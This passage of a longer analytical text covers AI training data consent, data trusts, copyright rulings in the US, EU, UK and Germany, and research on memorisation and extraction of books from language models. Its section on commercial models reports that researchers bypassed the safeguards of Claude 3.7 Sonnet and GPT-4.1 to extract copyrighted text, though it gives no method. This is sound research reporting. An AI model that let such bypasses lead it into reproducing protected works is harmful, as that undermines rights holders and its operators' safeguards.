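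Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows how a community can apply these ideas to AI. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading phrases in the Māori language. About 2,500 people recorded over 300 hours of speech in ten days, which the broadcaster used to build its own speech recognition system. Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship. It allows uses that benefit Māori people and has refused to hand the recordings to large technology companies.

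Of these schemes, Te Hiku's comes closest to meaningful consent. The speakers agreed to be recorded for a purpose they understood, and Te Hiku, an organisation they knew, decides on each later use. It can refuse a new project or end an existing one. Because it holds the recordings on its own terms, it can also remove them from future training.

However, its protection comes mostly from possession, like any company's de facto ownership of data it keeps behind a password. That protection doesn't cover Māori speech that other people have put online. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that can transcribe Māori and many other languages. In *OpenAI's Whisper Is Another Case Study in Colonisation* (2023), members of Te Hiku's team protested that OpenAI had trained it on well over a thousand hours of Māori speech, and asked where the recordings had come from and who had agreed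 to their use.

Collective authority also raises the question of who speaks for the group. A tribe's elected government is an obvious representative, though members may still disagree with it. There is no obvious representative for speakers of a language scattered across several countries, or for a bakery's customers. Te Hiku has a strong claim because it has a relationship with speakers of its language and has worked for the language for decades. A self-declared representative of all French bakers would have no such relationship or record of work.

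### A trust for everybody's data

A data trust would let an institution with legal duties to the people concerned decide how their data is used. *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes many small trusts that people could choose between. Trustees would use their members' data rights for them, bargaining with companies and objecting where necessary. One trust might favour medical research, and another might refuse all commercial AI. The baker could join the one that suited her and leave if its policies changed. But few people would join a trust to protect a single portrait in a directory, and a trust could do nothing for people who didn't join.

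In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a public data trust that would scrape the internet, treat the result as a commons and license it to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. The public would receive money to offset harms such as unemployment, and the trust would give people a say in how companies use their data. Governments could push developers to use only the trust's data through regulation, checks on their training data and benefits for those who cooperated.

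Unlike India's levy, the plan would not reserve the money for copyright holders, so the baker could benefit like everyone else. The trust could also impose conditions, such as a ban on generating pictures of private individuals. But it would copy her portrait without asking, which is what she objects to. In the EU it would still need a legal basis under the GDPR. Her consent would consist of a vote for the government that set up the trust, in an election where millions of others voted on unrelated issues.

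The trust could at least make objections easier. She could object once, to one body, and every future version of the dataset would leave her out. The trust could not recall the models that developers had already trained, and companies that scraped the web before the trust existed would still have their own copies. To bring those companies into the scheme, the trust would need a way to tell whether a developer had used data from elsewhere.

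## Does training on protected works need permission?

The photographer never agreed to let anyone train on his portrait, but any developer who used it copied it at least once. Whether the developer needed his permission depends first on the country. American judges decide case by case, after the copying has happened, whether unlicensed copying was fair use. EU law gives advance permission to copy works for automated analysis but lets right holders opt out. Neither the U.S. Supreme Court nor the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on training yet, so the available rulings come from lower courts, which disagree.

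### The four factors of fair use

Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. The American copyright statute tells judges to weigh four factors together.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose. The Supreme Court made this idea central in a 1994 case about a rap parody of the song "Oh, Pretty Woman". It tightened the test in 2023, in a case about a silkscreen of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol's foundation had licensed to a magazine. Warhol had worked from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, who also licensed pictures of Prince to magazines. The Court held that the new look did not excuse a use with substantially the same purpose. A developer would say that it copied the baker's portrait to learn how words relate to pictures,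 while the portrait exists to show customers who bakes their bread. That argument gets weaker if the developer uses the finished product to sell portraits of shopkeepers to directories.

The second factor, the nature of the work, rarely decides a case. Creative works get more protection than factual ones, and unpublished works more than published ones.

Judges then look at how much the copier took and whether it needed that much. Training normally uses whole works, but copying a whole work can still be lawful. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan millions of complete books for a search engine, because the index needed the full text and readers saw only short snippets.

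The fourth factor is the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value. It counts the sales a novel loses when people buy a cheap copy instead, which copyright exists to prevent, but not the sales it may lose to a harsh review. Lost licence fees are harder to classify. Every unlicensed copier could have paid for a licence, so if all lost fees counted, the factor would always favour the right holder. American courts have tried to avoid this circular reasoning by counting only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The appeals court in New York used that formula in 1994 against Texaco, whose scientists photocopied journal articles although a clearing house sold permission to do so.

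### How ROSS trained its search engine

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training considered a search engine for lawyers, built by ROSS Intelligence, that generated no text of its own. A user typed a question in plain English, and the software returned passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. To teach the software which passages answer which questions, ROSS hired LegalEase Solutions to write examples.

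LegalEase and a subcontractor produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save time, the writers based many questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A headnote is an editor's short summary of one legal point in an opinion, with a link to the passage it summarises. The "great" answer in a memo was most often the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so ROSS benefited from the editors' matching as well as their wording.

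Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and ROSS closed its platform the next year, blaming the cost of the case. ROSS's own expert found 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions they summarised. A question that resembles both the headnote and the opinion could have come from either, but one that resembles only the headnote almost certainly came from Westlaw. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, checked all 2,830 and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243. He did not grant judgment on the other 587.

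Bibas (2025) revised his own 2023 opinion and rejected fair use as a matter of law. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, agreed with him. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

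### Were the headnotes original?

ROSS argued that copyright did not protect the headnotes. Nobody owns the law, and Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language and to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible. That leaves them much less room for creativity than a portrait does. But *Feist* requires only minimal creativity, and the judges held that the headnotes met this standard because an editor had to decide which points mattered and how to express them. None of the 2,243 headnotes repeated a judge's words exactly, and the consultant Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court left open whether one that did would qualify.

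In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that supports wider access to knowledge, objects to the court's treatment of the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright protects none of them, because protecting the words would mean protecting the idea. A short, accurate statement of a legal rule seems a likely candidate for merger. If a judge has held that a landlord must give thirty days' notice, there are few ways to say so in a sentence.

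The way Bibas chose the 2,243 headnotes partly answers the merger objection. Each headnote differed significantly from the text of the opinion, so there were at least two ways to state the point, though two may still be few enough for merger to apply. The objection is strongest for the shortest headnotes, and it matters beyond legal publishing because much training data consists of brief factual summaries.

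### Purpose, ease and amount

ROSS argued that its use was fair because it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers, whereas Westlaw shows them to lawyers. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but they called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a tool for the same purpose.

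ROSS relied on the Google Books case, but Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading the books and could lead people to buy them, while ROSS wanted customers to leave Westlaw. ROSS also cited cases in which software companies had copied code to make their programs work with someone else's. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Those companies had to copy the code to reach its unprotected parts, whereas ROSS had ten million free opinions from which to write its questions.

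The two courts disagreed on the third factor despite having the same facts. Bibas had decided it in ROSS's favor, along with the second factor. On appeal, ROSS pointed out that it had taken only about 22,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or 0.08%. Brinsa explains that the appeals judges were not persuaded, because each headnote is a complete work and ROSS did not need any of them. This reasoning could hurt developers, since each photograph in a dataset is also a complete work, even if the dataset contains billions of others. But it depends on the finding that ROSS had no good reason to copy.

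The judges said that ROSS's conduct counted against it to whatever extent good faith still matters. According to the opinion, ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in ROSS, after Westlaw's terms had been pointed out, and an employee used a student account while hiding where he worked.

### What ROSS decided about licensing markets

ROSS had advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. This is ordinary competition from a substitute, which is how Brinsa describes the court's finding on market harm.

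According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), the court found, as a second ground, that the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text was "rapidly developing", and that the absence of licences to outsiders did not disprove this. Thomson Reuters had itself used headnotes to train an AI-powered search function, so they did have value for training. Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

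That conclusion goes too far. In summarising the holding, Montgomery-Reeves relies on ROSS's aim of competing directly and its highly similar purpose, and states no general rule about licensing. Mills also writes that the Third Circuit affirmed *Bartz*, a California case that court never heard. If the quotation is accurate, an emerging market for training licences counted further against a company already trying to replace the product it had copied from. A developer who does not compete with its sources could still argue that the licensing market should count for less.

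The trial court had gone further. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that Bibas found harm to a potential market for AI training data sufficient, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes as training data. He also called the fourth factor, market effect, the most important. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) called that ranking an obvious error because the Supreme Court no longer ranks the factors in a fixed order. But he thought the result on market harm might be reasonable, since ROSS had set out to build a substitute.

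*First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026), published before the appeal hearing, listed three differences between ROSS and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. ROSS's system was not generative, the material was low in creativity, and the competition was more direct. The first and third differences favour the big developers, and the second favours the authors suing them, because a novel gets stronger protection than a headnote. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

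### Anthropic's books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative models within two days of each other. Both found that the training in their cases was fair use, but their reasons conflict.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a central library and selected training data from them.

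Judge William Alsup treated each kind of copying separately. He found training highly transformative, and compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce rival authors. He also allowed the scanning, because Anthropic had paid for each book and merely replaced a paper copy with a digital one. But he did not excuse the pirated books, which Anthropic had kept as a permanent collection, including some it might never train on. He held that a later fair use could not justify pirating them.

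The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Anthropic had filters to stop it from doing so. Alsup said that a case about infringing outputs would be different. He also refused to count lost training licences as harm, reasoning that copyright does not entitle authors to that market.

After Alsup allowed the owners of the pirated books to sue as a class, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the files. Mills dates the settlement's final approval to July 2026. The settlement covers about 480,000 works, at roughly $3,100 each. American law allows damages between $750 and $150,000 per work where the infringement is wilful, so Anthropic could in theory have owed from about $360 million to $72 billion.

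The $3,100 is a poor guide to the price of training on a book, though people now cite it as one. Anthropic paid it for having pirated the books. Under Alsup's ruling, the company could have bought a second-hand copy of each, scanned it and trained on the scan, and owed the authors nothing more. The settlement also prevented an appeal, so no higher court has reviewed his reasoning.

### Meta's books

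Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but wrote that in many circumstances it would be illegal to train on protected works without permission.

The authors lost because of the harms they chose to argue. They said Llama could reproduce their books, but tests designed to extract the text got no more than about 50 words from any of them. They also said Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, which Chhabria rejected as circular. He thought a third argument, which he called market dilution, might have won. A model trained on romance novels can produce endless new ones, and these could ruin the market for the originals even if they copied no sentences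 from them. The authors had barely mentioned this argument and offered no useful evidence for it. Chhabria stressed that his ruling covered only these thirteen authors.

Chhabria thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was wrong, because a child taught to write cannot flood a market with books. Dilution fits the statute's reference to the value of the work, but it counts competition from works that do not infringe as harm, and copyright has normally left authors free to write another romance novel. The harm would also be hard to attribute to any one plaintiff's book. The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed a version of the dilution theory a month earlier, but no appeals court has accepted it for AI training.

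The judges also differed on piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as an infringement in its own right. Chhabria judged the downloads mostly by their ultimate purpose, which was training, though he left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them.

### The OpenAI cases in New York

The next major American ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling copyright cases against OpenAI. They include the Authors Guild's class action, filed in September 2023 with George R. R. Martin and John Grisham among the named authors, and the New York Times suit of December 2023, which also names Microsoft. The defendants have asked Stein to rule in their favour without a trial. In late October 2026, the two sides were still filing arguments on those motions, and he had not ruled.

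The Times alleges that OpenAI's models can reproduce its articles word for word, so Stein may have to consider the kind of evidence that was missing in *Bartz*. He must follow the appeals court in New York, but not the Third Circuit or the California judges. The New York court decided both the Google Books and Texaco cases, and each side can cite one of them in its favor.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents right holders, filed a brief supporting the authors and publishers. It argues that training has no transformative purpose, and that the 2023 Warhol ruling undermines the older cases the defendants rely on. It also points to a working market for training licences, including OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, Amazon's with the New York Times, and several between record companies and AI music firms.

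These deals weaken the circularity objection. When the authors in California sued, a judge could say that they only hoped to sell training licences. By 2026 companies were buying such licences regularly, including OpenAI, the defendant in this case. OpenAI can answer that a company may pay to avoid a lawsuit, or to get a convenient archive and new articles every day, and that none of this shows it needed permission to train. How much of the price was for permission and how much for the service is a question of fact that the contracts might help answer.

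### The European exception

EU law sets a rule for text and data mining instead of relying on a defence. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations, and creates two copyright exceptions for it.

Article 3 lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries and museums copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Right holders cannot opt out of this exception or remove it by contract.

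Article 4 covers mining by everyone else, including commercial developers, for any purpose. They too need lawful access, and may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply if the right holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", which for online content can mean a machine-readable signal. Commercial developers with lawful access to a photographer's portrait may therefore mine it without paying him unless he has reserved that use.

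The definition of text and data mining is broad enough to include training, since fitting a model's parameters is an automated way of finding patterns. Some right holders argue that lawmakers in 2019 were thinking of research tools and never meant to cover models that write articles and draw pictures. However, the EU's AI Act of 2024 also supports the broader reading, because it requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs. That requirement would have little point if Article 4 did not apply to them.

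Another objection relies on the three-step test, which EU law takes from international treaties. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the right holder's interests. A right holder could argue that a rule covering almost everything on the internet is not a special case. Defenders of the exception can answer that the opt-out, if it works, preserves the market for anyone who wants to sell licences.

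### A photograph in Hamburg and newspapers in Amsterdam

The German photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures in the dataset LAION-5B. The nonprofit LAION had downloaded it from a picture agency's website to check with software whether it matched its caption. LAION then published the web address and the caption but not the picture. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs from collecting its content.

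Hamburg's Higher Regional Court ruled for LAION in December 2025, as a lower court had in 2024. It applied both the general exception and the research exception. The agency's prohibition, written in ordinary English, did not prevent the general exception from applying because Kneschke had not shown that software could have recognised it as an opt-out in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The research exception applies even if there is an opt-out.

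The case is the closest any court has come to deciding one like the baker's portrait, but it has two limits. LAION built a dataset and did not train a model, so the court's remarks on training go beyond the copy in dispute. The court's reasoning about opt-outs also depends on the technology available in 2021. Today a language model can read a website's terms and tell that they forbid mining, so a written opt-out that was invalid in 2021 might be valid in Hamburg now. In May 2026 the Danish appeals court in the BoligPortal case applied a stricter test, asking what ordinary scraping software would recognise.

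DPG Media and other newspaper publishers sued HowardsHome, a company that scanned news sites and sent its clients summaries and links. The publishers had used their robots.txt files, which software can read, to exclude particular AI crawlers by name, including OpenAI's. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that this did not reserve their rights against HowardsHome, whose crawler was not on the list.

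Right holders could avoid both faults identified in these rulings with a signal that excludes all crawlers, but that would also remove their sites from search engines. The mining exception rests on the assumption that right holders can refuse easily, but the cases so far suggest that many cannot.

### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice received its first generative AI case from Hungary. Like Company, a news publisher, sued Google after the Gemini chatbot summarised one of its articles, about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked about both the chatbot's answers and its training.

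On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026) not to answer the questions about training, which he considers hypothetical. He reasons that nothing indicates Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers. He discusses the questions anyway, but warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. In his view, training involves reproduction, the general mining exception covers it in principle, and the three-step test does not require a different result.

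He is stricter about a chatbot's answers. A chatbot that looks up news articles to answer a question would infringe the publishers' right in two situations, when it gets round measures that restrict scraping and when the article's form of expression is so recognisable in the answer that readers no longer need the original. An ordinary summary of the facts about the dolphins would be lawful on this view.

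The Court of Justice has not given judgment. It often follows its Advocates General but does not have to. If it accepts his advice that the training questions are inadmissible, it may say nothing about training.

In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition lawyer Thibault Schrepel found that 34 of the opinion's 239 numbered points make claims about the market. Of those 34, 18 cite no source and none cites a competition authority, although five such authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. Schrepel does not say that the claims are false, and accepts that several are standard.

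He mainly disputes Szpunar's view that publishers would have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. A party has a strong bargaining position if it loses little by refusing a deal. Szpunar himself notes that Google's crawlers serve both search and the chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them risks disappearing from search results. A publisher that loses Google's search traffic may lose most of its readers, while Google could replace one Hungarian news site with another.

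This criticism is persuasive about chatbot answers, but less so about training. Since 2023 Google has offered a separate robots.txt setting that keeps a site out of the training of its Gemini models without affecting its place in search. Publishers can refuse that use with little downside, but refusing gives them no power to demand a fee if Google can train on other people's articles. Szpunar himself assumes that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue, yet he concludes that the exception applies. In the United States, those assumptions would count against the developer under the fourth fair use factor.

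### Japan and India

Japan gives developers more freedom. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use a work in any way necessary, for profit or not, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Extracting word statistics from a novel, unlike reading it, does not count as enjoyment. Right holders cannot opt out, but the rule does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice their interests. Guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for AI analysis. The rule also does not cover training a model on one illustrator's pictures to produce more pictures with the same recognisable expression, because the purpose is to enjoy that expression.

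India has no copyright exception for text and data mining. Its Copyright Act permits fair dealing only for listed purposes, such as private use including research, criticism and the reporting of current events, so a commercial developer's use must fall under one of them. The news agency ANI brought the test case against OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. The court framed separate questions about storing ANI's articles for training and about using them to produce answers. It also asked whether it could hear the case when OpenAI's servers were in the United States. The Indian government's proposed levy would replace permission with payment, making the question about storing articles for training much less important.

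### Which facts change the answer

A judge could accept the results of all three American cases, because ROSS copied from a company in order to replace it, while Anthropic and Meta trained general-purpose systems on books by people they did not directly compete with. If Anthropic had trained a model only on Westlaw's headnotes to sell legal research, the Third Circuit's reasoning would apply almost unchanged, even though the model could write new sentences. Similarly, a developer who used the photographer's portraits to build a general image generator has a better defence than one who used them to offer bakers cheap portraits.

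How the developer got the copy matters in both America and Europe. Alsup would not excuse pirated books, and both European exceptions require lawful access. The directory published the portrait openly, so neither rule helps the photographer. The photographer's position would be different if the portrait had been behind a paywall. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers made this kind of claim against Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it bypassed technical barriers on their sites as well as copying their articles. A court could find the training fair and still hold a developer liable for how it gained access to the works.

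The court decided the Meta case on evidence of harm, and the photographer would need such evidence too. He could show that clients had stopped hiring him and started using generated portraits, but that would support Chhabria's untested dilution theory better than the traditional argument that a generated image substitutes for a particular picture. An existing agreement to license his portfolio for training would probably help more, at least in a court that accepts harm to licensing markets, as the Third Circuit reportedly did.

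In Europe he would not have to prove such harm, because the case depends mainly on the opt-out. An opt-out that software could read on the day of the download would defeat the general exception but not the one for research organisations. This gives developers a reason to rely on datasets assembled by a nonprofit. The nonprofit's copy may be lawful despite an opt-out, but a company that later downloads the same pictures makes its own copies and needs its own legal justification.

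Finally, copyright is territorial, so it matters where the developer made the copies. In its London lawsuit, Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. If a French photographer's portrait was copied straight from a web server to a data centre in Virginia, American fair use may govern the training, even if he placed an opt-out on the page. Under the AI Act, which is meant to close this gap, providers who sell models in the EU are expected to respect European opt-outs wherever they train. But public authorities enforce that duty, and it does not itself give the photographer a claim for copyright infringement.

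## Does a trained model contain its training data?

The model could give the photographer a claim in Europe even if it was trained in Virginia. If its parameters hold a copy of the portrait, anyone who copies the model also copies the portrait, and the photographer can object wherever that happens. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that a company would then make an infringing copy just by downloading the model to its server, unless fair use or another exception excused it. This would be true even if the model never produced the portrait.

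Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, as they have with bootleg DVDs. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a court could do the same to a model. Whether a model contains its training data also affects the baker's right to erasure.

### How a model can hold a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that came next in the training examples more probable. Most passages only slightly improve the model's general ability to predict how sentences continue. But some affect the parameters so specifically that the model, given the opening of the passage, assigns a high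 probability to each correct token in turn.

Extraction means recovering a memorised passage by getting the model to write it out. Cooper (2026) stresses in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model may have memorised text that nobody can extract. So a failed extraction doesn't rule out memorisation, though a successful one is good evidence of it.

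A model much smaller than its training data cannot memorise all of it. A four-gigabyte image generator trained on two billion pictures, for example, would have room for about two bytes per picture, enough for two letters of text. It could still store a few of the pictures in detail.

### Computing the chance of a word-for-word copy

Researchers have extracted passages of training data from language models since at least 2021. The usual test gives a model 50 tokens from a book and checks whether it writes the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens, about 37 words, is the accepted minimum because any competent model will sometimes produce a short phrase by chance.

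Cooper and colleagues compute the probability of an exact match instead of running the test thousands of times:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token after the opening, p₂ is the probability of the second given the opening and the first, and so on. If the model gives each correct token a 50% chance, p is less than one in a quadrillion. At 90% per token, p is about 0.5%, and at 99% it is about 60%. The researchers count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

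The researchers repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book, which meant about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The results show the share of each book that the model can reproduce. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages over random samples, from which an individual author can learn very little.

A high probability might only mean that the prose is predictable, so the researchers ran the test where memorisation should have been impossible. They tried copyrighted books on Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, and books published in 2025 on Meta models trained before then. Almost nothing passed the threshold except text that appears all over the internet, such as copyright notices, lines from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech.

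### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

The main experiment covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. Most models had memorised little of most books, but some had memorised much more of certain books.

The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta. Each figure is the share of the book that falls within 50-token passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

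| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B (EleutherAI) | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
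| Pythia 12B (EleutherAI) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce more than two-fifths of *Harry Potter* in pieces, with each piece taking two attempts or fewer on average. Researchers used the first few words of the first chapter to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. The model had also memorised virtually all of George Orwell's *1984*, but it could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3.

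Given these numbers, Meta cannot argue in court that its model contains only general patterns, and Kadrey cannot use the results for *Harry Potter* to show that the model contains *Sandman Slim*. The differences between books also make class actions harder, since authors in the same class may have different claims about what is in the model.

Exact matching misses passages with even one altered word, although copyright can still cover them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures near matches as well. In one case, the estimated probability of an exact copy was zero, but the model had an 86% chance of producing a version with only a few small changes. Extraction risk was generally higher for larger models. *The Great Gatsby* was much easier to extract than Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, which hardly any of the models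 had memorised.

### Books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its parameters secret and add safeguards against copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, two of them out of copyright. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book nearly exactly.

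Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with direct requests. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 still refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude also produced almost all of three other books, one of them in copyright. Most of the experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text.

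The researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, and they reported the best run for each model and book. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a typical novel can be extracted, or to which company's model is worst. They do show that a model that refuses to recite a book may still have memorised it. By the time the study came out, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot.

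A more dramatic result has attracted people preparing lawsuits. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) further trained three commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. In the most extreme cases, a model appeared able to reproduce 85% to 90% of a book.

Cooper, who co-wrote many of the other studies in this field, considers those figures invalid. The measure counts any run of five matching words, such as "two cups on the table". The researchers generated a hundred versions of every excerpt, so they compared each book with about a hundred times its length in generated text. The prompts contained detailed summaries in the original order, often with exact phrases from the book. The researchers removed overlaps of five words or more, but shorter hints remained. They also ran no control tests like those Cooper and colleagues used.

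Cooper's criticism seems right about the headline figures, but Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, as genuine extraction.

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court ruled for GEMA. According to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), the court found two kinds of reproduction, one when the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and another when the chatbot displayed them.

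EU copyright law covers direct or indirect reproduction "by any means and in any form", so the court thought it enough that people could perceive the lyrics indirectly, with technical help. DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement?* (2026) explains that because the lyrics could be displayed on request, the judges found sufficient evidence that the model stored the works themselves, not just information derived from them.

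OpenAI could not rely on the text and data mining exception. The court divided development into preparing the data, training the model and using the finished model. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports its reasoning that a memorised text is a copy that remains in the model and no longer serves any analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) stresses that the judgment still applies the exception to training that does not lead to memorisation. This distinction is hard for developers to apply, because they may learn what a model has memorised only after training it.

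Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the court treated a few selected outputs as revealing the true nature of AI training. The objection is fair as applied to the court's more general remarks but weaker against its finding on the lyrics, because selected examples can prove that a model contains nine songs without showing how many others it contains.

OpenAI has appealed. Meanwhile, the Munich court applied the same idea to music on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against the song generator Suno over six compositions. Conventus Law reports that the court treated the model's memorisation of the compositions as a reproduction in Germany, separate from the training in the United States. The photographer could use this reasoning to get around the Virginia problem if he can show that the model has memorised his portrait.

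### Photographs in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. By then Getty had dropped its training claim for lack of evidence, along with a claim over the model's outputs. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that the database right claim ended because it depended on those two claims.

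Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an infringing copy that somebody else made. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) explains that Getty argued the model's parameters were an "infringing copy" because Stability would have infringed copyright by making them in Britain. Getty did not try to show that the parameters contained its photographs.

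Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible article, such as a model, can infringe, but she held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) describes her finding that exposure to copied photographs altered the model's parameters, which learned patterns and features from the photographs but never stored their visual information.

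She later gave Getty permission to appeal. According to Tobitt (2025), she thought the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software in general. The appeal was still pending in April 2026. Even if Getty wins, Stability may avoid liability for the web version of its model. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that only the downloadable version enters Britain, while the web version runs on servers abroad, so its users presumably import nothing.

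### Did the facts differ, or the law?

GEMA v OpenAI and Getty Images v Stability AI differed mostly in their facts. GEMA could show the judges that the model reproduced the lyrics. Getty did not present any photograph that Stable Diffusion had memorised, and its argument did not require one. Getty's claim was also much broader than GEMA's. If it had succeeded, a model could have counted as an infringing copy of every unlicensed work used to train it, including works that left no recoverable trace.

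Getty's photographs might also have been harder to find in the model. In 2023, researchers extracted the near-duplicate of Ann Graham Lotz's picture from Stable Diffusion, so that model family can memorise images. But they searched for 350,000 of the most often repeated pictures in the training data and recovered only about a hundred. A portrait that appears once, in a directory of bakers, is unlikely to be recovered this way.

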